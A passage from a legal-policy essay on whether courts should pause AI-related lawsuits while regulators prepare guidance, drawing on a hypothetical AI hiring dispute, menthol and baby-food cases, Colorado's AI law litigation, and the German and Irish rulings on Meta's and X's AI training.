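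People may also act differently depending on when they expect the law to arrive. Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* presents a model in which lawmakers announce when a preventive rule will take effect, and citizens then decide how much to spend on their own precautions. Lawmakers who act too early may make mistakes that better information would have prevented. But the later the date, the less citizens spend, so the best date is earlier than it would be if nobody reacted. Similarly, a vendor that expects a ruling in six months has more reason to pay for a bias test now than one that expects a ruling in three years. The comparison is loose because the lawmakers and citizens in the model share a goal, such as preventing floods, while the chain and the applicants clearly don't.

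### The case for waiting

The chain's best argument is that a regulator can replace guidance that turns out to be wrong, while a court usually has to wait until another case raises the same point before it can correct a mistaken ruling. By then, employers may have redesigned their hiring around the first ruling.

This danger grows with the number of courts that have to follow the ruling. If the EU's Court of Justice misunderstood how chatbots work, courts in all 27 member states would have to apply its mistake until the Court corrected itself or legislators changed the law. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) raised a similar worry about *Like Company v Google*. They found the Hungarian court's questions unclear about the facts, partly because the court had confused chatbots, language models and search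 engines. They feared that a "rash decision" would push Europe toward an economy in which foreign multinationals supplied AI as a licensed service, without settling whether creators had consented or how to share the revenue. They wanted the Court to be careful about what it decided, but they did not ask it to wait.

A ruling by the applicants' judge carries less risk. If she sits in a US trial court, her ruling binds no other judge, and the losing side can appeal. Other courts may still copy her reasoning if hers is the first decision on the question.

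Judges also have trouble telling which of two technical experts is right, and waiting can help show whether other experts agree. In *Delay and Its Benefits for Judicial Rulemaking Under Scientific Uncertainty*, Allensworth argues that the US Supreme Court has used delay this way in antitrust law. The Court declined to change a rule when a new scientific argument first appeared, then changed it because of that argument once academics agreed on it.

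The regulator's consultation could be useful for the same reason. If vendors, employers and disability groups all agreed that a recruiter should read the transcript before seeing the score, the judge could trust that test more than if the chain's own expert had proposed it. Consultation takes time, and critics often complain that procedural requirements slow agencies down. Nielson replies in *Optimal Ossification* that delay can be valuable in itself.

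Finally, guidance gives every court the same text to start from at the same time, though judges may reject it. Without it, one court might require recruiters to watch the whole recording while another accepts a glance at the score, and a national employer could end up running two hiring systems.

These arguments are strongest when the uncertainty is shrinking and an early rule would do little immediate good. Fagan and Khan summarize earlier economic models that include both among the conditions for delay. The hiring dispute meets the first condition, since the regulator is already revising its draft, but not the second, because people apply for jobs at the chain every week.

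### The case for ruling

The applicants are suing under laws already in force, and legislators didn't make those laws depend on regulators' guidance. In the EU, the Charter of Fundamental Rights also entitles them to a hearing within a reasonable time.

Part of the applicants' claim is for compensation, and even Allensworth, who defends judicial delay in antitrust, accepts that courts can't always wait in such cases. In lawsuits over toxic substances, courts can't put off new scientific questions because the law has to compensate people and deter harmful conduct, even though this leads to more uncertainty and error. The hiring dispute is much closer to those lawsuits than to the Supreme Court's revision of an antitrust rule, since the applicants say that the chain has already harmed them.

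A regulator may also never finish. *How Congressional Delegation Shapes How Fast Agencies Regulate*, a short summary of political science research, reports that US agencies sometimes take years to issue a rule that Congress authorized, or never issue it. Agencies tend to issue rules quickly when Congress explicitly commands them to, but not when it only grants them broad power. The research concerns binding rules, so it gives only a rough idea of how agencies treat guidance. Still, the judge could reasonably lower q for a regulator that has no legal duty to publish anything. Even a regulator with such a duty may miss its deadline, as the European Commission did with its high-risk guidelines.

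The party asking for more time often benefits from the delay. The chain saves on recruiters' wages while the case is paused, and it can use those months to lobby the regulator for a weaker test. A company with an honest question about the law would gain in the same way, so these benefits don't prove bad faith.

Delay may even change the eventual ruling. Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend makes this argument about American copyright cases in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026). As businesses invest in a practice, a ruling against it becomes more disruptive, and judges become more reluctant to issue one. He thinks it will now be very difficult for any judge to hold that companies infringe copyright by training language models on material freely available on the internet.

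The formula can include this effect. Suppose each month of delay raises the chance of a wrong ruling by one percentage point, because judges give too much weight to what companies have already spent. With E at $60 million, that adds $600,000 to the monthly cost and shortens the break-even time in the hiring dispute from 9.6 months to 6.

Wilf-Townsend's evidence for this effect is suggestive at best. He describes *Bartz v. Anthropic* as the only copyright ruling so far to create major liability for an AI company. It led to a $1.5 billion settlement, but the judge based liability on piracy and avoided finding that training itself was illegal. A judge who believed that training was lawful would have ruled the same way. The effect is also likely to be weaker for hiring tools, since a retail chain can go back to having people read applications far more easily than an AI company can rebuild its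 models.

Delay doesn't always help companies that want to use AI, either. Wilf-Townsend notes that health care companies may avoid AI tools while they don't know who would be liable for mistakes, and he concludes that nobody can tell in advance who will benefit from slow courts. It is easier to tell in a particular case. The chain already uses its tool, so every month without a ruling favors the chain.

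A pause can also deprive the regulator of information, because a court can order companies to hand over evidence that they might not volunteer in a consultation. In *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the parties have fought over access to training data and to records of millions of users' chatbot conversations. If the hiring chain had to disclose its access logs, and no confidentiality order kept them from the regulator, the regulator might learn that recruiters open fewer than one in a hundred low-ranked recordings, and might then write a stricter test. If the court pauses the case before the chain discloses the logs, the regulator has to finish its guidance without them.

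### How long a ruling takes anyway

Copyright lawsuits over AI suggest that a ruling could take years even if the court doesn't pause for regulators' guidance, though both sides may argue as if the judge could rule immediately. Heather Meeker's *AI Copyright et al Litigation Scoreboard Sorted by Complaint Date* lists two lawsuits that authors filed on the same day in July 2023, and their progress has differed widely.

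| Lawsuit | Filed | Progress by 11 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | 7 July 2023 | The court ruled for Meta on fair use on 25 June 2025, after almost 24 months |
| *Silverman v. OpenAI* | 7 July 2023 | Combined with similar cases; no fair-use ruling after 40 months |
| *Authors Guild v. OpenAI* | September 2023 | Combined with similar cases; no fair-use ruling after about 38 months |
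| *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI* | December 2023 | Combined with similar cases; no fair-use ruling after almost three years |

Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In April 2025, a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, his court was due to reach the stage of ruling without a trial in August 2026. The parties asked for that ruling in September, and on 6 November Stein allowed the filing of 56 amicus briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). He will need time to read them before he rules, and appeals could then take much longer. As of 5 November, US courts still hadn't settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*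 (Williams, 2026).

The parties spend much of the time on disputes about evidence. Wilf-Townsend found that the docket in the *Times* case had more than 1,300 entries by May 2026. Early that year, it grew from entry 1,082, a request for logs from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, to entry 1,266, a letter about questioning an expert. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

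Plaintiffs also keep filing new cases. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's continually updated *Master list of lawsuits v AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024) had 84 lawsuits on 24 February 2026 and 90 two weeks later. Wilf-Townsend cited a count of 105 copyright lawsuits in May. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) reports another eight in November. The master list counts every lawsuit, even if a court later combines it with others, so the number of separate disputes is smaller.

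A claim by three job applicants should be resolved faster than a fight between publishers and some of the world's richest companies. Courts can also act quickly when they have to, as one did when it temporarily blocked the US Defense Department from labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk. But employment cases have their own delays. In December 2025, a federal judge in California was still dealing with the notice process in an AI age-discrimination case. Mealey's *Judge Won't Stay AI Discrimination Case Pending U.S. Supreme Court Petitions* (2025) reports that the judge refused to pause the case while the Supreme Court considered two petitions about similar group lawsuits. The judge thought the harm of having to reassess the notice process was speculative and didn't outweigh the harm that delay would do to the plaintiffs.

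Regulators aren't obviously faster than courts. If the European Commission adopts its high-risk guidelines on the last day of 2026, it will have taken almost 19 months from the start of its first consultation.

Slow litigation weakens the argument for a pause, because the guidance may arrive before the ruling anyway. Suppose the chance of that in the hiring dispute is 60% without a pause and 80% with one. The pause adds only 20 percentage points, so its benefit is 0.2 × 0.20 × $60 million, or $2.4 million, and the break-even time falls from 9.6 months to 2.4.

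A few more months would matter even in a case that could take two years, though the chain might argue otherwise. The applicants would wait longer, and the tool would reject more people each month. A better course is to let the parties collect evidence first and consider a pause only when the judge is ready to rule on human review. By then the guidance may have arrived, or the access logs may have made it unnecessary.

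Wilf-Townsend wants lawmakers to rely less on private lawsuits for basic rules about AI, and more on regulators, clear safe harbors and independent auditors. He also wants judges to reconsider the value of further evidence when a field is changing this fast. The chain could quote the first recommendation, and the applicants could quote the second. The second is more useful to a judge who already has the case. She can't write a safe harbor, but she can set an early date for deciding whether anyone reviewed the three applications.

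## Setting the terms of a pause and ending it

If the judge pauses part of the applicants' case, the wording of her order will largely determine how long they wait. Courts have sometimes tied a pause to an agency's final decision and set no date for revisiting the case. This went badly wrong in *Reeves v. 7-Eleven*, the menthol cigarette case.

### A six-month pause that lasted almost eighteen

Two smokers, S.J. Reeves and H. O'Malley, claimed that 7-Eleven misled customers by shelving menthol cigarettes next to ordinary ones, as if both were equally harmful. The FDA had already proposed to ban menthol cigarettes. Both sides asked the court to wait for the final rule, and Judge Royce Lamberth paused the case until one took effect or the FDA announced that it would not proceed with one.

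| Date | The FDA's rule | The lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | The FDA proposes the ban, and later sets August 2023 as its target for the final rule | |
| November 2022 | | The smokers sue |
| February 2023 | | Lamberth pauses the case |
| September 2023 | The FDA has missed August and now promises the rule by the end of the year | The smokers ask him to lift the pause |
| Early 2024 | The FDA has missed that date too and aims for March | They are still waiting for his answer |
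| Spring 2024 | The FDA misses March and changes its target to "To Be Determined" | |
| 29 July 2024 | | Lamberth lifts the pause |
| January 2025 | The government withdraws the rule | |
| 2025 | | The court dismisses the case |

Lamberth's first order provided for the FDA finishing or abandoning the rule, but not for the agency repeatedly postponing it. FDA Law Blog's *Into the Ashtray* (2025) recounts that in September 2024 an FDA official was still telling Congress that the agency had "not abandoned" the rule. Under the order's original wording, the pause would have lasted at least until 21 January 2025, when, Tobacco Reporter's *New Administration Withdraws FDA's Menthol Ban Bid* (2025) reports, a government filing listed the rule as "withdrawn". Even then, 7-Eleven might have objected because the filing came from the White House office that reviews regulations, not the FDA.

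7-Eleven first opposed the smokers' request by citing the FDA's promise of a rule by the end of 2023. When no rule came, it argued instead that the timeline had never been certain and was unrelated to the reasons for the pause.

Lamberth then went through the usual four factors again. The FDA knew more than he did about the dangers of menthol. But courts often decide claims about deceptive sales practices, a ban would not have conflicted with a ruling on what 7-Eleven should have told its customers, and the smokers had never taken their complaint to the FDA. He concluded that the delay outweighed the benefit of the agency's expertise.

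Those three weaknesses had existed from the start. When Lamberth granted the pause, he relied on the fact that the rule and the lawsuit both concerned the sale of menthol cigarettes. But the FDA was deciding whether shops could sell them, while the smokers were complaining about how one company had displayed them. Both sides wanted the pause, so neither had a reason to point out this difference.

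The pause also delayed the argument that ended the case. Lamberth had given 7-Eleven until 30 days after the pause to respond to the complaint. When 7-Eleven responded, it asked for dismissal, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed that putting two products on the same shelf, by itself, conveys nothing to customers about their relative risks. The court assumed for that ruling that menthol cigarettes were more dangerous. The FDA's answer would therefore have made no difference, and the court could have considered the argument in spring 2023.

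### How much delay is too much

When he lifted the pause, Lamberth cited several earlier rulings on slow agencies. In *Rohr Industries* (1983), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia reasoned that the case for deferring to an agency is strong when the wait is short but much weaker when it may last years. It warned that during a long wait "[w]itnesses vanish, memories dim". A recruiter in the hiring dispute who handles 200 applications a week will probably remember nothing about three of them a year later.

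The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also cited two cases involving delays of about two years. In *Alpharma v. Pennfield Oil* (2005), the Eighth Circuit refused to wait for the FDA, partly because nearly two years had passed since the agency's first notices and it showed no sign of finishing. In *National Communications Association v. AT&T* (1995), the Second Circuit declined to leave a telecoms dispute to the FCC because a potential delay of "even two years" more than outweighed any benefit.

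These cases don't set a two-year limit. The two years had already passed in *Alpharma*, but they were a forecast in the AT&T case, and the judge hearing the applicants' case also needs a forecast.

An agency's decision to abandon its timetable can be reason enough for a court to stop waiting. In *White v. Beech-Nut Nutrition Co* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered claims that baby food contained toxic metals. The trial court had dismissed the case in January 2023 so that the FDA could set limits first, starting with lead by April 2024. The FDA then abandoned that timetable. The appeals court revived the case without weighing the four factors, because waiting would probably have added several years.

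*White* is not binding precedent, but it has had some influence. In August 2026, *heavy weather for heavy metals in infant food* (Tushnet, 2026) described a court that relied on it in a case about infant formula. The FDA had promised more guidance on metals in formula four months earlier but had given no timeline, and the court declined to wait.

The law firm Phillips Lytle (2024) suggested that *White* was a mistake, since the health risks of metals in baby food are complex questions of science and policy. The firm has a fair point about the FDA's expertise, which the appeals court never denied. But the court may have been too pessimistic about how soon the FDA would act. The FDA finished its limits for lead in January 2025, only a year after the ruling, although the lawsuit also concerned arsenic, cadmium and mercury.

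As in *Reeves*, the trial court then turned to an ordinary legal question, whether the buyers had suffered any economic injury. In *In re Beech-Nut Nutrition Company Baby Food Litigation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York rejected the buyers' first theory of injury, partly because they had not alleged that the food was unusable or worth less than they had paid. By then the case was more than four years old. Two cases don't prove a pattern, but they give a judge good reason, before agreeing to wait, to hear every argument that could end a claim without the regulator's help.

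### The yogurt case and its escape clause

The order in *Kane v. Chobani*, the yogurt case that the chain would probably cite, was better. The Ninth Circuit thought an FDA answer was "apparently imminent" but let the trial judge shorten the pause if that proved "illusory", as the law firm Hunton reported. The judge could therefore act on a delay without waiting for the FDA to admit that it had given up.

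The agency finished half of the work quickly. In May 2016, two months after the ruling, it published final guidance advising companies not to call sugar "evaporated cane juice". But by early 2025 it had still not defined "natural", the term on which it had requested comments. Courts have kept deciding cases about the term without a definition. Perkins Coie's *Notable Ruling Roundup* describes a March 2025 decision in which a New York court dismissed a lawsuit over a stevia sweetener labeled "100% Natural".

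A judge who waits for two answers should therefore let each part of the case resume separately. Otherwise, a claim that the agency has already made easy to decide may be delayed for years by one that the agency never addresses. A weakness of the Ninth Circuit's clause is that someone has to persuade the trial judge that the agency's progress has become illusory. In *Reeves*, the smokers made their request a month after the first missed date and waited about ten months for a ruling. An order that ends automatically on a fixed date avoids the wait for a ruling.

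### The agreed pause in Colorado

Lawsuits against a regulator raise a different problem, because the parties can agree to suspend the law as well as the case. In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block a state law on AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The 2024 law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but state legislators were considering replacing it. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked for a pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

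Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado granted it on 27 April. His order in *X.AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026) has three main terms:

- All deadlines in the lawsuit are suspended.
- xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules under the 2024 law or its replacement.
- The attorney general may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. This also covers a replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

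The pause has already spared the court from working on a ruling that would have been useless almost immediately, because the state replaced the law. Legislators introduced a new bill on 1 May, and it passed the state senate within a week, according to Proskauer's *Major developments put Colorado's AI law on ice ahead of implementation* (2026). The governor signed it on 14 May, 17 days after Chung's order, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The new law also drops many of the provisions that xAI attacked, so the court may have nothing left to decide on some or all of xAI's claims, according to *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group.

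xAI gained the most. It got protection from the law without having to prove that it would probably win or that the law would cause it irreparable harm. It had less success in Minnesota, where it sued in July over a state ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The two laws are very different, so this doesn't mean that xAI would have lost in Colorado.

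Weiser gained too, since he didn't have to defend a law that was about to disappear. Other companies also gained, because the order covers all violations of the law, not only xAI's. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) described the order as a short-term reprieve for businesses that develop or use AI covered by the law.

The people these systems assess had no part in the agreement. Chung found that a pause "does not negatively impact nonparties", but he gave no reasons. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* points out that only the attorney general could act against violations of the 2024 law. Once he promised not to, nobody else could have enforced it. The promise mattered little under that law, which the legislature repealed before it took effect.

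It could matter more under the new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. After a system contributes to a decision against someone, the company using it will have to explain the decision in plain language and describe the system's role (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Draft rules specify what an employer must tell a rejected applicant and who is qualified to do the human review that applicants can demand (summarized in Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*). But individuals still can't sue under the new law, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*).

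Suppose the state adopts its rules on 15 December 2026. xAI then has until 12 January to ask for an injunction. If the court takes three months to rule, the protection covers every violation up to 26 April. Even after the pause ended, the attorney general could not act against an employer that rejected someone in February and never explained why, so the order excuses violations as well as postponing enforcement.

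The loss is limited. People can still sue under discrimination law, and until 2030 the new law gives companies 60 days to correct most violations. Weiser has also said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but the order makes no exception for such violations.

The defendant, Attorney General Weiser, also partly controls the timing. xAI's 28 days start when final rules exist, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* confirms that Weiser's office has to write them. State law requires him to adopt rules before 1 January, but Chung's order sets no date of its own if Weiser is late. The order also has no fallback if xAI never asks for an injunction, in which case Weiser would probably have to return to court before he could enforce the law.

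The rules are slightly behind schedule so far. The office promised a revised draft by 23 September, but the one it produced is dated 6 October. At the end of October, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the final rules would appear only shortly before the law took effect. Consumer groups could also comment, and a lawyer from EPIC testified at the public hearing on 26 October. People outside the lawsuit could therefore influence what the rules require, but not how long the attorney general must wait to enforce them.

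### A model order for the hiring dispute

Suppose the hiring case is now six months old. The access logs show that a recruiter looked at each applicant's score for about ten seconds and opened none of the recordings. The judge can no longer settle the human-review claim by finding that nobody looked at all, and she has already rejected the chain's other arguments for ending it. The regulator says it expects to publish its final guidance in about three months, and the bias experts are still working.

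She could reasonably wait, as long as she limits the pause to the one ruling that the guidance might change.

| Term of the order | Reason | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| The court postpones its ruling on one question: does a ten-second look at the score, without the recording, count as human review? | The regulator has to be answering the same question, not just writing about the same subject | A new draft leaves the question out |
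| Within 14 days, the parties send the regulator that question and the agreed facts, and ask for its view within 60 days | A short reply might make the rest of the pause unnecessary | The regulator doesn't reply, or only mentions the coming guidance |
| The chain and the vendor keep all recordings, scores and logs, and the version of the tool that scored the applicants. The recruiters testify within 45 days | Companies delete data, and witnesses forget or change jobs | A log is missing, or a recruiter leaves before testifying |
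| The discrimination claim continues, including the exchange of evidence and the experts' work | The guidance has little bearing on it | The chain cites the pause as a reason to withhold documents |
| Until the ruling, a recruiter watches the recording of everyone whom the tool ranks too low for an interview | New applicants shouldn't bear the cost of the wait | The logs show recruiters closing recordings after a few seconds |
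| Every 60 days, the chain reports on the regulator's progress and on how many low-ranked applicants got an interview after a recruiter watched their recordings | The judge learns about delays without relying on the applicants to investigate | Each report moves the expected date back by another two months |
| The pause ends automatically after 180 days | Nobody should have to ask for a ruling that is already overdue | The chain wants an extension but has no firm publication date |
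| Certain events end the pause earlier | The reason for waiting may disappear before day 180 | The parties argue about whether an event has happened |

The 180-day pause gives the regulator twice as long as it says it needs and is still well within the break-even time of 9.6 months. The judge could allow one 60-day extension if the regulator had confirmed in writing a publication date that fell within it. The chain should have to request the extension at least 30 days before the pause ends, so that the case doesn't stay on hold while she considers the request.

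She should define the events that end the pause early so that anyone can check them:

1. The regulator answers the question, in final guidance or in a letter to the court.
2. It drops the project, withdraws its publication date without setting a new one, or sets one later than day 180.
3. It publishes a version that doesn't address the question.
4. The chain breaks its promise to watch the recordings, or evidence goes missing.

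The second event would have ended the pause in *Reeves* by spring 2024, when the FDA replaced its target date with "To Be Determined". With a 180-day limit, the case would have resumed in August 2023.

The order also has to make someone responsible for contacting the regulator. Agencies often expect the parties to bring them the court's question, which a judge might not realize. The FCC published instructions for parties in this position, *Primary Jurisdiction Referrals Involving Claims Under the Communications Act* (2014). The parties in the hiring dispute should send one joint letter, because separate letters would probably describe the ten seconds very differently.

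The chain may fear that its promise to watch the recordings will look like an admission that its old process was illegal. The judge can address this by stating that neither side may use the promise as evidence of what the law required before. She should also state that the pause doesn't excuse anything the chain does during it. Otherwise, the chain might later argue, as companies in Colorado could, that the agreement excused its conduct during those months.

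The judge will need to interpret the reports. Suppose recruiters watched 400 recordings in the first 60 days and invited none of those applicants to an interview. The tool might have ranked all 400 correctly, or the recruiters might be treating its ranking as final. To check, she could have both sides' experts review a random sample of 40 recordings with the scores hidden. If the experts would have interviewed several of those applicants, the promise isn't protecting anyone, and she should end the pause or demand stronger protection.

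People who apply to the chain during the pause aren't parties to the case, and the three applicants who are might accept weak protection for them in return for a good settlement. The judge can guard against that by sending the order to the equality body and allowing it to ask her to end the pause early. The equality body would also see the 60-day reports, with applicants' names removed.

If there is no final guidance by day 180, the judge rules on the material she has, including the logs, the recruiters' testimony, the draft guidance, the public comments on it and perhaps a letter from the regulator.

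## Ruling on an urgent application while regulators are undecided

Suppose the chain plans to launch its tool in nine days. A disability group asks the court to stop the launch while the regulator's draft guidance is still out for comment. If the judge pauses the case until the final guidance appears, the tool goes live on schedule, just as it would if she refused to stop the launch. She can postpone her ruling on whether the tool is lawful, but she has to decide now whether the chain may use it in the meantime.

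### What a court can examine in a few days

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court set out what an applicant must show to get a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the full trial. The applicant must be likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and the balance of hardship and the public interest must favor granting it.

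A German civil court asks whether the applicant has a valid claim and whether the matter is urgent. It reviews the law only summarily. The judges don't have to be fully convinced of a fact; they only have to find it slightly more likely to be true than not. Much of the evidence is written statements "in lieu of an oath", and falsifying one is a crime.

A simple formula shows why a test based only on likelihood can mislead. Let p be the chance that the practice is unlawful, H the harm it would do before a full ruling, and C the cost of holding up a lawful practice for the same period. Stopping the practice does less expected damage if:

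p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose p is 40%, H is $3 million and C is $1 million. Letting the practice start has an expected cost of $1.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for stopping it. A court that asks only whether a breach is more likely than not would still refuse the order. This matters most when nobody can undo the harm. The chain could interview rejected applicants again, but a company can't easily remove a person's data from an AI model already trained on it.

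### Two interventions in 2024

The best-documented European example concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In March 2024 it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead authority, that it wanted to train its language model on adults' public posts. It planned to start on 26 June. The DPC raised several concerns and Meta paused the plan that month, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), so no court had to rule on it.

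X, formerly Twitter, had already been using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok when the authority applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act. Kelly and O'Shea explain that this section lets the authority seek an order suspending, restricting or prohibiting the use of personal data when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The authority had never used this power before.

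X objected that the orders would be "draconian", according to Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data to train AI*. But on 8 August 2024 it gave the court an undertaking, a formal promise, to stop the processing the next morning. The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) reports that the undertaking covered posts X had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The Journal reported that it would last until the case returned to court in September. X then made it permanent and the court struck out the case, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* (2024). X also agreed to delete the datasets, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*.

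The undertaking protected users within a day, far sooner than a ruling on the merits could have. But it left Meta and the Irish authority without a court ruling on whether a company may train AI on public posts.

### The request for Opinion 28/2024

On 4 September 2024, the Irish authority asked the EDPB general questions about AI models. Fahy reported for Reuters that Dale Sunderland, a commissioner at the Irish authority, hoped the answer would enable "proactive, effective and consistent" regulation across Europe.

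The GDPR gives the Board eight weeks to adopt such an opinion and allows an extension for complex subjects. The Board's chair had the complete file on 16 September and used the extension. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December, just over 13 weeks later. The European Commission's high-risk guidelines have taken far longer. The opinion was quicker mainly because the Board had a legal deadline and a short list of questions. A court can't request an opinion from the Board, but it can ask a data protection authority whether it has requested one or intends to.

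The central question was whether a company can train a model without asking people for consent. The GDPR allows this if the company has a "legitimate interest", which involves a three-step test from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice:

1. **Interest.** The company must describe a lawful interest clearly and precisely. It has to be real and present, not speculative, but it can be commercial.
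2. **Necessity.** Using personal data must serve that interest, and no equally effective method may intrude less on privacy. Training on anonymized or synthetic data is one alternative to consider.
3. **Balance.** People's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. It matters whether they could reasonably expect this use, which depends on whether the data was public, how they were connected to the company, what privacy settings it offered and whether they gave it the data directly. Safeguards can tip the balance.

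The opinion accepts that AI training can pass this test. It doesn't say that Meta's training did, because the second and third steps depend on facts about the particular company, such as how well its safeguards work.

### Fifteen days in May

Meta revised its plan after the opinion and announced a new start date of 27 May 2025. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer group in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training before it began.

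| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 April | Meta announces the training |
| 30 April | The consumer group sends Meta a warning letter |
| 12 May | The group applies for an urgent ban |
| 21 May | The Irish authority publishes a statement listing Meta's improvements and expecting a report from the company in October |
| 22 May | The court hears the case for six hours. The data protection authority in Hamburg, where Meta has an office, voices serious concerns |
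| 23 May | The court rules for Meta |
| 27 May | The court publishes its reasons, Hamburg drops its own planned action and Meta starts training |

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), citing press reports, wrote that the Hamburg authority wanted to ban Meta from training AI on German users' data for at least three months, and that Meta had until 26 May to respond.

The fullest account of the hearing is in *AI hot mess*, a critical article on the German cases by Paulina Jo Pesch, who teaches data protection law at a German university. She spoke to two people who attended, one on the consumer group's side and one an independent observer, and she reports that their accounts matched. The three-page official minutes record that the Hamburg authority made a statement, but not its content.

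### The court's reasons under the GDPR

The judges worked through the three steps. They accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional customs, and the Hamburg authority agreed that AI training could be a legitimate interest.

On necessity, the consumer group suggested that Meta could instead use anonymized or synthetic data, or train only on people's conversations with its AI. Meta had to show that less intrusive methods wouldn't work as well, but only to the lower standard of proof for urgent cases. Taylor Wessing notes that Meta persuaded the court that it had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and found them less suitable. Hamburg's doubts about necessity were limited to especially intrusive details such as license plates and credit card numbers, and the court thought that Meta's removal of identifying details addressed those doubts.

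The balance of interests was closer because the court found that users could expect AI training only on what they had posted since 26 June 2024, the start date Meta first announced. It still allowed the use of older posts because users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private. Several authorities, including Hamburg's, had urged people to object in time, according to Euronews (2025).

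An objection did not protect people who appeared in someone else's posts, and nobody could object on behalf of an institution's account, such as a kindergarten's. The judges acknowledged both gaps but considered the risk to these people fairly low, because the posts were already public and a single mention would probably be lost among so much data. Meta also said that it would leave deleted data out of future training, so that the model would gradually retain less of it.

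Meta's use of sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, was harder to justify. The GDPR generally prohibits companies from using such data, and the Court of Justice had held that one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under the ban. The ban has an exception for information that people have obviously made public themselves. The Cologne judges accepted that this exception didn't cover a friend's illness mentioned in a user's post, but they held that the ban applied only once the friend asked Meta to remove the data.

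The judges took this idea from a 2019 ruling on search engines and supported it with the AI Act, because EU lawmakers wanted Europe to lead in AI and knew that training requires enormous amounts of data. This is the weakest part of the judgment. A person who doesn't know that she appears in a stranger's post can't ask for its removal, and a general wish to lead in AI is little help in interpreting an older ban in another law. The judges said that a court hearing the full case would have to consider asking the Court of Justice.

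### The Digital Markets Act and a decision the court hadn't read

The consumer group also relied on the DMA, which bars the largest platforms from combining a person's data from different services without consent. Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one training dataset. The court held that "combining" means deliberately linking data about the same person, for example to build a profile. It noted that the rule grew out of the Bundeskartellamt's case about Facebook profiles, and reasoned that the option to consent makes sense only if the rule concerns individual users.

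Some German scholars read the rule more broadly, and the court acknowledged that their reading had some merit. The DMA is meant to stop large platforms from exploiting the advantage they gain by pooling data from several services, and pooled data could give Meta that advantage in AI even if it builds no user profiles. Pesch thinks this purpose should have decided the question.

At the hearing, Meta argued that an unpublished European Commission decision of 23 April supported its view. A national court must not contradict such a decision. Pesch's sources say the argument took three hours. Meta first refused to produce the text because it contained business secrets, then emailed an excerpt of less than two pages. According to the sources, the judges read it and said the training would clearly break the DMA, but the next day they ruled the opposite.

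Pesch accepts that judges may change their minds after a hearing. But the excerpt could prove little. The judges wrote in their published reasons that it described combining as something that concerns one person's data, but didn't show whether that description was complete. *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, is more confident and says that the Commission also distinguished such combinations from the use of de-identified data for AI training. Pesch says that the full decision concerns personalized advertising and doesn't explain how far the rule extends. The judgment supports this more cautious reading.

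The DMA lets national courts ask the Commission for an opinion, but the Cologne judges said they had no opportunity to do so in an urgent case. Pesch's sources say the judges suggested waiting two or three months, or starting with data from only one platform, and that Meta rejected both. The Commission published the decision on 18 June, 26 days after the judgment. Meta had already postponed the project by eleven months, and one more month would have let everyone involved read the decision they were arguing about. However, German procedure may not have let the court impose that delay without first finding a probable breach.

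### How far the court relied on the Irish authority

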